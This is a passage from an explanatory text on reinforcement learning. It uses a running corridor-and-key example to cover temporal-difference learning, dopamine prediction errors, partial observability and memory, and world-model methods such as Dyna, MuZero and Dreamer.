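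The TD error also accounts for Egger and Miller's result. A signal that always follows another by half a second barely changes the prediction, so it produces almost no error and has almost no power to reward. In this scheme, even a cue with a high value is rewarding only if it raises the prediction.

### How the door's reward works its way back

The task is much harder for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the corridor. We can ignore the random payments, start every value at zero and set α to 1, so that each update replaces the old prediction completely. In the first run with the key, the agent loses 1 at step 0 and then gets nothing until the door, where it receives 10. Only the value of the last state changes. In the second run, the agent moves from step 9 to a state it now values at 10, so the value of step 9 rises to 10. The third run raises the value of step 8, and so on. The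 value of step 1 changes in the tenth run, and the decision to take the key gets credit in the eleventh.

Until then, the agent has learned only that taking the key reduces its reward by 1. If it therefore stops trying the key, the credit never arrives. Smaller learning rates make the problem worse, because each state passes back only a fraction of what it receives. With α = 0.1, taking the key starts to look worthwhile after about 72 runs with it. A Monte Carlo learner's estimates would show the difference within a few runs.

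TD(λ) shortens the process by keeping eligibility traces, with a decay factor of γλ, for states as well as actions. Each TD error then changes every prediction in proportion to its trace:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e_t(s).$$

With λ = 0, each step changes only the latest prediction, so the door's reward takes eleven runs to reach the estimate for taking the key. With λ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the trace for taking the key is still 0.35 at the door. The reward of 10 therefore adds 3.5α to the estimate for that action in the first run, which more than offsets the loss of α at step 0. With λ = 1, the reward adds the full 10α, as in Monte Carlo learning.

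A learner that relied on traces alone permanently stopped taking the key when its decay factor fell from 0.81 to 0.79. TD(λ) has no such threshold in the corridor, provided the agent keeps trying both actions. A lower λ slows learning, but the values of the intervening states eventually carry the rest of the credit back.

### The price of learning from one's own predictions

Bootstrapping means correcting one prediction towards another. It spares the agent from learning from all the randomness in a whole run's rewards, as a Monte Carlo learner does. For example, a one-step TD learner credits taking the key with −1 plus the predicted value of the next state. That sum includes no random reward from the current run, although past rewards have affected the predicted value.

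The drawback is bias, a systematic error that doesn't average out over runs. A prediction that starts at zero distorts every prediction that depends on it until the agent corrects it. In the corridor, this error fades with practice, as long as the agent can tell whether it has the key.

Suppose the agent observes only its position, so step 1 has the same estimated value whether or not the agent took the key at step 0. A one-step learner then values taking the key at 1 less than leaving it, and prefers to leave it however many runs it completes. Monte Carlo learning compares the actual totals, so it correctly finds that taking the key is better by 9. TD(λ) falls between the two, with an estimated difference of −1 + 10λ¹⁰ when γ = 1. At λ = 0.9 this is about +2.5, which is enough to choose correctly but far below the true difference.

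### Dopamine and the TD error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the brain computes something very like the TD error. They drew on recordings from neurons in monkeys' midbrains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the burst came after the signal instead of after the juice. When expected juice failed to arrive, firing dropped at the time the juice was due.

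The errors in the corridor follow the same pattern. At first, the reward at the door produces an error of 10. After training, the agent already expects 10 when it reaches the door with the key, so the error is zero. If the door jams and the agent gets no reward, the error is −10.

A stricter test is whether the size of the dopamine response follows the equation. The 2013 review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task in which monkeys worked through several steps, with rewards becoming more likely towards the end. The discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence, where a large reward was near and others were still to come. Dopamine responses closely matched the prediction errors calculated from these sums.

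More recent work has traced part of the calculation to a circuit. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports experiments on the nucleus accumbens, the forebrain region whose core rats seem to need in order to learn from delayed food. Dopamine there strengthened certain neurons' responses to the sights and sounds that had just preceded it. When the experimenters stimulated those neurons, dopamine activity tracked the current level of stimulation, multiplied by a factor γ below 1, minus the previous level.

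During long, steady stimulation, the dopamine response settled below its baseline, and it settled lower when the stimulation was more frequent. This is consistent with the TD calculation, which gives $\gamma V - V$ when the value stays at $V$, a negative result whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. If dopamine simply tracked change, a constant input would produce no response.

This is good evidence that the circuit can compute TD errors, but it doesn't establish how much of an animal's learning depends on them. Some researchers argue that dopamine instead helps animals work back from a reward to its cause.

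### More than one number about the future

The standard TD account uses one discount factor and gives each state one value. That value doesn't separate how large a reward is from how far away it is. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 ten steps away has the same value as a reward of about 3.5 right now.

A second value with a different discount factor can distinguish a small immediate reward from a large distant one. With γ = 0.5, the immediate reward of 3.5 still counts as 3.5, but the distant reward of 10 counts as only 0.01. If the agent knows that a single reward is coming, it can work out the reward's size and delay from the two values.

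Dopamine neurons seem to provide such a range. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals became faster, and discounted future rewards differently, from the lower part of the striatum to its upper outer part. (The striatum is a large structure deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens.)

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded from individual neurons in mice during two tasks. Each neuron discounted rewards exponentially but at its own rate, according to *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, an account from Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department. Researchers had previously taken this variation for noise. Masset and colleagues also trained artificial agents, and those with several discount factors solved complex tasks more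 efficiently than those with one, particularly when the link between actions and rewards changed over time.

A companion paper in *Nature* by Margarida Sousa and colleagues reached the same main conclusion. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the Lisbon institute where they worked, the population of dopamine neurons encodes a map of possible rewards by time and size. The two groups coordinated publication but ran their experiments independently, which makes the shared finding more convincing. Neither study establishes how an animal uses this information to make decisions, which Masset names as the next question.

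A mixture of discount rates might also explain why people and animals change their minds as a reward gets closer. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built an agent from many small learners, each with its own discount factor, which voted on what to do. If the discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward $k$ steps away is

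$$\int_0^1 \gamma^k\,d\gamma = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Behavioural experiments often find hyperbolic discount curves, which fall steeply at first and then flatten. A single TD learner can't easily produce such a curve because its discount factor is the same at every step, but Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that a few dozen learners that each discount exponentially come close together.

In the corridor, such an agent would not follow its own plan. One step before the key, it discounts the loss of 1 for taking the key to 0.5 (a half) and the door's reward of 10 to 0.83 (a twelfth), so it plans to take the key. At the key, the loss counts in full but the discounted reward has risen only to 0.91, so the agent leaves the key behind.

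Another approach is to store the expected reward at each future time. Researchers at Indiana University are developing models with such a timeline, which is detailed for the near future and coarser further ahead. An agent can then adapt to a new deadline without relearning the task. Suppose the corridor will close after step 8. The timeline for taking the key contains −1 now, an average of 0.5 at each of steps 1 to 9, and 10 at step 10. The expected rewards through step 8 total 3 with the key and 4 without it, so the agent should leave the key. An agent using the ordinary values of 13.5 and 4.5 would still take it.

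In principle, an agent could recover a timeline of future rewards from values with enough different discount factors, by solving one equation for each reward. In practice, similar discount factors give nearly identical values, so small errors in the values become large errors in the timeline.

A timeline of average rewards, even an accurate one, can't distinguish a door that always gives 10 from one that gives 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. Sousa (2024) proposes a method that would distinguish them by learning the joint distribution of reward times and amounts. An agent that needs at least 15 by step 10 could use that information. The method takes more memory because it stores a table of possibilities for each state, while a simple TD learner stores one number.

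### What a value cannot be used for

All of these predictions summarise how good a situation has been, without recording why. Suppose the trained agent sees, before it sets out, that someone has removed the prize from behind the door. Its stored value for taking the key is still 13.5, and the agent cannot tell from that number that 10 of it came from the door. A full timeline would help little, because it would still list a reward of 10 at step 10 without linking it to the door or the key.

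So the agent takes the key, finds nothing and corrects its value for the last state. Ignoring the random payments, with one-step updates and a learning rate of 1, it takes the useless key ten more times before the correction reaches step 0. To leave the key behind on the first run, it would have to know that the reward of 10 came from the door and that the key had no other use.

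## What an agent must remember for a later reward to make sense

TD learning works only if the next prediction reflects what the agent has just done. This is why a one-step learner that sees only its position in the corridor keeps leaving the key behind. If it puts the key in a bag at step 0 and can't see it afterwards, its stored value for the next position is the same as if it had never picked up the key.

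### A key the agent cannot see

If the agent takes the key in half of its runs, the door pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the agent learns to value the door at 5. The random payments add an average of 4.5, so the agent values step 1 at 9.5 whichever choice it made at step 0. One-step TD learning therefore values taking the key at −1 + 9.5 = 8.5 and skipping it at 9.5, although the true averages are 13.5 and 4.5.

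More practice doesn't help. As the agent skips the key more often, the door's learned value falls, but this lowers the value of both choices equally, so the gap between them stays at 1. The TD error at the door is +5 in runs with the key and −5 in runs without it, which is evidence that something is wrong, but both errors update the same stored value and cancel out.

Monte Carlo learning avoids this problem because the learner's record of the run includes both the action and the total reward, even though the agent itself no longer keeps track of the key.

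Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) describe a more general form of the same failure in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, two starting points lead to places that look identical, with no immediate reward. Only one starting point reliably leads to a later reward of 2. One-step TD learning gives both starting points the same value, while averaging over whole runs gives them different values.

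Whole-run averages can't help when the right action depends on something the agent can't see. Singh and colleagues give an example with two rooms that look the same and two actions, A and B. Action A earns *R* in the first room and moves the agent to the second, where B earns *R* and moves it back. The wrong action in either room loses *R* and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always chooses the same action earns *R* at most once and then loses *R* at every step. An agent that chooses by coin toss earns zero on average. But an agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B, and it loses *R* at most once. The reward an agent can lose by not remembering has no upper limit, because *R* can be arbitrarily large.

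### Beliefs and learned memory

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) formalizes a partially observable problem by adding the probability of each observation in each state to the usual list of states, actions and rewards.

One complete solution is to keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, write the update as

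$$b_t(i) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t=i)\sum_j P(s_t=i \mid s_{t-1}=j,\,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(j).$$

The sum is the probability of state $i$ before the new observation, given the old beliefs $b_{t-1}$ and the last action $a_{t-1}$. The first factor then gives more weight to states in which the observation $o_t$ was likely, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent has forgotten whether it took the key, but the key would rattle on half the steps if it were in the bag. The agent starts with a belief of 1/2 that it has the key. A silent step lowers this belief to 1/3, a second silent step lowers it to 1/5, and a single rattle raises it to 1. The value of the door is ten times the agent's belief, so the agent can again learn accurate values with TD learning. An agent that remembers taking the key doesn't need the rattle, since its belief is 1 from the start.

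A belief state contains all the information in an agent's past that helps predict the future, but to compute it, the agent must know the probabilities of the transitions and observations and track every hidden state, including those that don't affect reward. The usual alternative is a learned memory. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers $h_t$ and updates it at each step from the old list and the new observation, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$. Training adjusts $f$ so that the list becomes useful for predicting reward or choosing actions. In the corridor, the errors of +5 and −5 at the door would provide a training signal, because the network could reduce them only by keeping track of the key.

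Hennig and colleagues trained networks only to predict value, on a task with 25 hidden states, and then checked whether the correct beliefs about those states could be read from the networks' activity. In two versions of the task, a weighted sum of the activity accounted for 61% and 67% of the variation in the beliefs, compared with 38% and 41% before training. A network with two units could also predict value accurately, but its activity resembled the beliefs much less, so good value predictions don't require a full belief state.

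An agent also needs a way to detect that its observations are incomplete. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) use the gap between one-step and whole-run estimates for this. In the hidden-key example, the whole-run estimate is 5 above the one-step estimate for taking the key and 5 below it for skipping the key. Both gaps vanish if the agent remembers the key. They proved that the gap is always zero when observations contain the full state, and almost always nonzero in a broad class of problems where they don't. They then trained recurrent agents to shrink the gap as well as to earn reward. These agents often did significantly better than ordinary recurrent agents, and never did worse.

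### Waiting in silence

In trace conditioning, a standard procedure in animal learning, a brief signal comes first, then a gap in which nothing happens, and then food, an air puff or a shock. The animal must remember the signal across the gap to link it to the outcome. In delay conditioning, the signal lasts until the outcome arrives. Learning across a gap seems to require additional brain regions. According to *Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning*, animals can learn to blink before an air puff using circuits in the brainstem and cerebellum if the signal overlaps the puff, but they also need the hippocampus and other forebrain regions if there is a gap.

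An eligibility trace can carry credit back across a gap, but it doesn't encode when the reward is due. When an expected reward fails to arrive, dopamine neurons pause at the time it was due, so something in the brain must represent the time since the signal. Early TD models of dopamine used a tapped delay line, a row of markers that switch on in sequence after the signal. Each marker has its own value, as each step of the corridor does.

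In *Timing and Partial Observability in the Dopamine System*, Daw, Courville and Touretzky (2002) pointed out that a model that tracks time with a row of markers fails when the timing of the reward varies. If the reward comes early, the markers keep advancing and the model still predicts a reward at the usual time. It therefore predicts a second dopamine response, a pause, which recordings don't show.

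They replaced the markers with two hidden states, "waiting for the reward" and "between trials", each with a range of likely durations. An internal model infers which state the animal is in, and TD learning attaches values to the inferred states. An early reward now means the wait is over, so the model predicts no further reward. If no reward comes for long enough, the model infers that the trial has ended without one. When the delay varies evenly over a range, the model also correctly predicts a stronger response to earlier rewards, whereas the delay line predicts the same response to all of them.

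Daw and colleagues gave their model the correct structure of the task and didn't simulate how an animal would learn it. They also acknowledged that simpler fixes might fit the few recordings available at the time.

Later experiments with mice provide a stronger test. In one that Hennig and colleagues describe, a reward followed an odour by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The dopamine response to the reward was smaller after longer waits when every trial was rewarded, but larger after longer waits when one trial in ten had no reward. The mice's beliefs explain the reversal. If a reward is certain, a mouse expects it more strongly with every moment that passes, so a late reward is less surprising. But a mouse that knows some trials are empty begins to suspect that it is in one. At the odour, it should put the chance of a reward at 90%. If it is still waiting when nine-tenths of the rewards would have arrived,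 that chance has fallen to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%, so a reward is more surprising. The wait looked and sounded the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the mice had learned about the task.

Similar results hold when mice have to choose. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports a task with two options in which the hidden state switched at random. Models that updated beliefs fitted both the choices and the dopamine signals better than models that didn't. But a brain could produce belief-like signals without computing beliefs explicitly, as the recurrent networks do.

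### When forgetting must cost reward

A belief state is enough for good decisions, but that doesn't show that an agent has to remember anything in particular. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a result about what memory is necessary when an agent might be in any of several situations, which they call domains, and isn't told which.

A new version of the corridor, for example, has no key but has a sign at step 1 that shows whether the door at step 10 opens with a push or a pull. The agent can't see the sign from the door. The right movement earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. At the door, the agent observes the same thing in both cases, but the right action is different.

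Let $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ be the most that the agent's expected discounted return falls short of the best possible in any domain. The theorem says that the agent's memory at the door must differ between the two domains if

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}.$$

ρ (rho) is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state. It is 1 in the corridor because every run gets to the door. $T$ is the latest step at which the decision comes up, which is 10 in the corridor, and $\gamma^T$ discounts the decision back to the start. $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest loss from taking a wrong action instead of a right one, which is also 10 in the corridor.

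The factor of ½ comes from the proof. Each mistake at the shared state reduces the expected discounted return from the start by at least $\gamma^T\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. The agent is there with probability at least ρ, so its chance of a mistake there is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}/(\rho\gamma^T\varepsilon_{\text{gap}})$. Below the threshold, this is less than one half, so the agent pushes more than half the time in one domain and pulls more than half the time in the other. If its memories were the same in both domains, it would push equally often in both, which is a contradiction.

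With γ = 0.9, the threshold in the corridor is ½ × 0.349 × 10, or about 1.74. An agent that ignores the sign and tosses a coin at the door falls short by exactly this amount, so the theorem's threshold can't be any higher here. The memories must also differ more as the agent gets better. If it falls short by 0.35, its chance of a mistake is at most 10%, and its two sets of memories must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

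Discounting weakens the requirement for distant decisions. If the door were at step 50, the threshold would be about 0.026. An agent could forget the sign, toss a coin and still come within 0.026 of the best discounted return, although it would lose an average of 5 at the door. The theorem does not apply to agents whose shortfall exceeds the threshold, so with a distant door it covers only agents whose discounted return is very close to the best possible.

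The result covers any kind of memory, including a learned one that doesn't represent probabilities. It requires only that memories differ where the right actions differ. (A second theorem in the paper adds conditions under which memory also reveals the environment's transitions.)

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent sees which arm it should reach, but the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in half of the runs. It can find out whether they are swapped only by trying them. An agent that always guessed would succeed half the time.

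| Agent | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last three observations and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 75% |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told about the controls | 100% |
| Recurrent memory, and told about the controls | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than guessing because training pushed it toward both turns at the fork, and it often failed to choose before time ran out. Having to infer the controls doesn't explain all of the recurrent agents' failures, since a recurrent agent that received information about the controls did no better. The results are averages over eight training runs per agent, so the differences between the agents with memory are uncertain.

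The researchers also tried to read the hidden condition from each agent's internal activity. On the first visit to the fork, they did no better than chance with any agent, since none had yet tried the controls. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the researchers were right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without it. This supports the theorem's main claim about memory, but the experiment used only one discount factor, so it didn't test how the requirement changes with distance.

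### Remembering an event and crediting an action

In the corridor with the sign, the agent has to remember the sign for nine steps, but the right movement at the door earns a reward immediately. In the original corridor with the key, the agent needs no memory to act well because its only decision comes at the start, but the benefit of that decision appears ten steps later.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a length for each difficulty. Memory length is how far back an agent's observations still matter for its present choice, prediction or reward. Credit assignment length is how many steps of reward one has to add up before the best action comes out ahead. For the key, this length is 11, because the first ten steps average a reward of 3.5 with the key and 4.5 without it, and the key comes out ahead only when the eleventh is added.

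They used these definitions to compare transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Transformers can refer directly to any earlier item in their input. In one maze, the agent saw at the start which way to turn at the end of a long corridor, and it lost reward immediately if it dawdled. The task required a long memory but a credit assignment length of only 1. Transformer agents solved it with corridors of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250.

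Ni and colleagues then moved the clue one step behind the starting point. The agent now had to step back to see it before setting off, and this step didn't affect its reward until the end. Both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. Stepping back increases the reward only if the agent already uses the clue at the junction, and it can't learn to use a clue that it seldom sees. The failure wasn't due to poor memory or exploration, because the first maze showed that the transformers had enough memory for the task, and the agents did reach the junction.

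A key-to-door task gave a similar result at 250 steps. Transformers helped with credit assignment at medium lengths of around 100 steps, and extra layers helped further, but not at long range. Their memory advantage over LSTMs was small in a visual task that required agents to remember a colour, and both stayed close to guessing over long delays. The experiments used fairly small networks and standard TD-based training, so other transformers might still learn long-range credit assignment.

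Later work suggests that the memory half of the problem is easier than it looked. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave agents recurrent networks with fixed random connections and trained only the parts that supplied the networks' input and used their output. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps, and in most tasks they matched agents with fully trained networks. A random network retains traces of many past events, so the agent only has to learn which to use.

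Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeCredit*, argue that an agent cannot tell which step earned a late reward if neither its internal activity nor its record of the run kept the relevant details. They trained simulated robots that received reward only at the end of each run, and used the activity of the robots' own networks to divide that reward among the steps. The method greatly improved results on four movement tasks compared with similar networks that didn't use it. These tasks didn't hide a clue from the agent, so they don't address the failure in the second maze.

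Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, though they still treat it as unsolved. They propose crediting an observation with how much it improves a later decision. In the corridor with the sign, the decision at the door is worth 10 to an agent that remembers the sign and 5 to one that doesn't, so the sign is worth 5. If the agent had to step back to read the sign, that action would receive the 5 directly, without waiting for the value to pass through the intervening steps. A learner could estimate the difference from old runs by removing the sign from the record and predicting the result again. Strauss and colleagues have proved that the credit never exceeds the action's true value when the estimates are exact, but they warn that errors could inflate it. They have not yet tested the method on a learning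 agent.

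## World models: working out the later payoff before it arrives

If the prize behind the door disappears, an agent that relies on stored values has to relearn them one run at a time. An agent with a world model stores the separate steps and their rewards, and adds up the rewards when it needs the total.

### What a world model contains

Planning needs a model with two parts, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) write as $(r, p)$ in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The transition part, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward part, $r(s, a)$, gives the average reward for that action in that state.

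In the corridor, one transition entry is that taking the key at step 0 leads to step 1 with the key. Another is that walking on from step 5 with the key leads to step 6 with the key. The reward entries are −1 for taking the key, 0.5 for each of steps 1 to 9, and 10 for reaching the door with the key. Each entry covers a single step, so the model doesn't contain the total of 13.5, which is all that a value function stores about taking the key.

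A state representation, such as the memory of a recurrent network, records the agent's current situation. Many world models make their predictions in terms of such a representation, but an agent can know that it has the key at step 5 without knowing what will be true at step 6.

Video generators predict what comes next, but often without taking the agent's action into account. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates models that predict the next observation from the past and the current action from models that use the past alone. If a generator of the second type learns from films of people in the corridor, half of whom take the key, it can produce a convincing film of either kind. But it can't show what would follow if the agent took the key, because it averages over whatever the people in the films did. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai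 AI Laboratory (2026) points out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that even a realistic generator is unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden facts, such as a key being in a bag.

Researchers use the term "world model" for all of these things. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by its image quality, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves an agent's results. They also distinguish a predictor that is good for one step from a simulator whose chained predictions are good enough to base decisions on. An agent needs such a simulator when the reward is ten steps away.

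### Planning step by step

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a basic planning method called model predictive control. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It proposes a sequence of actions for the next $H$ steps.
2. Starting from the present state, it uses $p$ to predict each next state and $r$ to predict each reward.
3. It adds up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the value of the state where the sequence ends.
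4. It repeats this for other sequences, takes the first action of the best one, observes the real result and plans again.

In symbols, it looks for the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) + V(s_{t+H})\right].$$

An agent that plans all eleven steps of the corridor predicts a total reward of 13.5 with the key and 4.5 without it. If it plans only five steps and ignores what comes after, it predicts −1 + 2 = 1 with the key and 2 without it, so it does not pick up the key. Adding the correct values for step 5, which are 12.5 with the key and 2.5 without it, brings the totals back to 13.5 and 4.5. A planner with a short horizon therefore depends on a value function to account for rewards beyond that horizon.

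The agent can learn the parts of the model in different places. Suppose it has picked up keys in another room, where each pickup gave a reward of −1 and the agent kept the key. It has walked the corridor without a key. A trainer has placed it in front of the door, sometimes with a key in its bag, and it received 10 if it had a key and nothing if it didn't. Its only reward for taking a key has been −1, but chaining these facts gives −1 + 4.5 + 10, so it takes the key on its first full run. This works only if the agent recognises that keys in the other room and in the corridor are the same kind of object.

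When someone removes the prize, the planner changes one number, the reward at the door when the agent has the key. The predicted total for taking the key drops to 3.5, and the agent leaves the key behind on the next run.

The difficulty is the number of possible plans. With thirty moves available at each of fifty turns, there are about 7 × 10⁷³ sequences, so a practical planner has to choose which ones to examine.

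### Dyna: one set of values, two sources of experience

An agent can also use its model between decisions. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, learns from real steps and imagined ones in exactly the same way. It keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and after a real step it makes a TD update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

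It then records in its model that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$ and $r$. Before the next real step, it picks several state-action pairs it has already tried, looks up the predicted results and makes the same update for each, as if it had just happened.

With one-step updates and a learning rate of 1, the door's reward took eleven real runs to reach the decision to take the key. A Dyna agent needs only one real run, followed by ten imagined updates in order from step 9 back to step 0. If it picks at random among the eleven steps of the run, each update it needs takes eleven picks on average, so the whole process takes about 110 picks. These picks require computation but no further trips down the corridor.

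Murphy points out that when the model is just a table of past results, imagining a single step is the same as replaying a memory of it. The model offers more than replay when it differs from the memories. For example, if the agent sees that the prize has gone and changes the entry for the door, imagined steps can lower the value of the key before the next run.

### MuZero: a model of rewards, values and moves

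Programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), plan with the rules of the game as their model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built a program called MuZero that learns its own model, which consists of three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\pi^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

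The first turns past observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising ($\pi^k$) and what the return will be ($v^k$).

To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds in the actions actually taken over five steps, and corrects the predicted rewards, values and action choices. The hidden state doesn't have to match the board or the screen, or contain enough information to redraw either.

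MuZero chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from the present state. Each simulation follows actions that look good or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new state. There, $g$ and $f$ supply the reward, the value and the promising next actions, and the search passes the result back up the branch. MuZero then chooses an action according to how often the search visited it. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

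MuZero, which was not given the rules, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best previous model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

How much search helped during play depended on the game. In Go, MuZero gained as much from extra search time as a program with a perfect model, even at 10 seconds per move, though it had trained with only about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the gains were slight and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero still played well with only one. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man without a model or search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Much of the benefit of search in Atari therefore seems to come during training, when search gives the network better moves to imitate.

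MuZero's model may be slow to learn to represent the key in the corridor. Until the agent has used the key to open the door, no later reward or value depends on having it, so training does not teach the model to record it in the hidden state. The five-step predictions also end well before the door, so the value estimate has to account for any reward after that.

### Dreamer: a policy trained in imagination

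In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller for a video game entirely inside a learned model, and the controller then worked in the real game without further training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their method was the first of its type to work at scale from images. The Dreamer programs build on the same idea.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its model condenses each image into a short code $z_t$ and keeps a memory $h_t$ of what came before:

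$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

The second expression predicts the code before the image arrives, and the third predicts the reward. Training also requires the model to reconstruct the image and to predict whether the run will continue.

The policy learns from imagined runs. Starting from a situation in the agent's stored experience, an actor network chooses an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and the process continues for 16 steps without any real images. A critic network estimates what would follow after the last step. Dreamer works backwards through the imagined run to compute a target for each step, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

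$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right].$$

This mixes the critic's predictions with the imagined rewards, as TD(λ) does. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without search.

The best-known test is finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. Finding one requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Each trained for nine days on one graphics processor, without human examples.

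Dreamer could learn the sequence leading to a diamond because it received a reward for each new item, which divided one very long delay into shorter ones. Its success doesn't mean that it linked the first piece of wood to a diamond 20 minutes later. Its discount factor was 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for about 5% of its full value. At the start of the game, with the diamond 24,000 steps (20 minutes) away, the diamond's discounted value has more than 30 zeros after the decimal point.

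*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested whether Dreamer 4 could learn to mine diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. This was harder than the task given to its predecessor, DreamerV3, because Dreamer 4 could not practise in the game. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it obtained an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent that adapted a large vision-language model to imitate the recordings got the pickaxe 11% of the time. Practising inside its world model made more difference for the later, harder items. Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed list of which item to pursue next, which helped it with the long delay.

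A person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of training video included recorded actions, the model still achieved most of the accuracy it reached when all of them did, so a video predictor may need relatively few examples of actions to become useful for control. However, its memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves, which could be serious for an agent carrying a key.

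Work in 2026 has mostly tried to make imagination broader and more reliable. Standard Dreamer follows one sampled future at a time. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) describes a version that explores several futures in parallel and keeps incompatible ones separate. It scored 4.5% higher on one task, with 28% less variation between runs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a method for robots that feeds the results of each improved policy back into the model, because a fixed model fails most often in situations that only the new policy reaches.

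### The successor representation

An agent can store more than a value without storing a full model. The successor representation is a table of how often each later state should follow from the present state and action, with distant visits counting for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,\tilde s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{1}(s_{t+1+k}=\tilde s)\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right].$$

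The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the agent is in state $\tilde s$ at that step and 0 otherwise, and the agent follows its policy π after the first action. It can learn the table by TD learning, treating each visit to a state as if it were a reward. It keeps the average reward $r(\tilde s)$ for each state in a separate list and combines the two:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{\tilde s} M^{\pi}(s,a,\tilde s)\,r(\tilde s).$$

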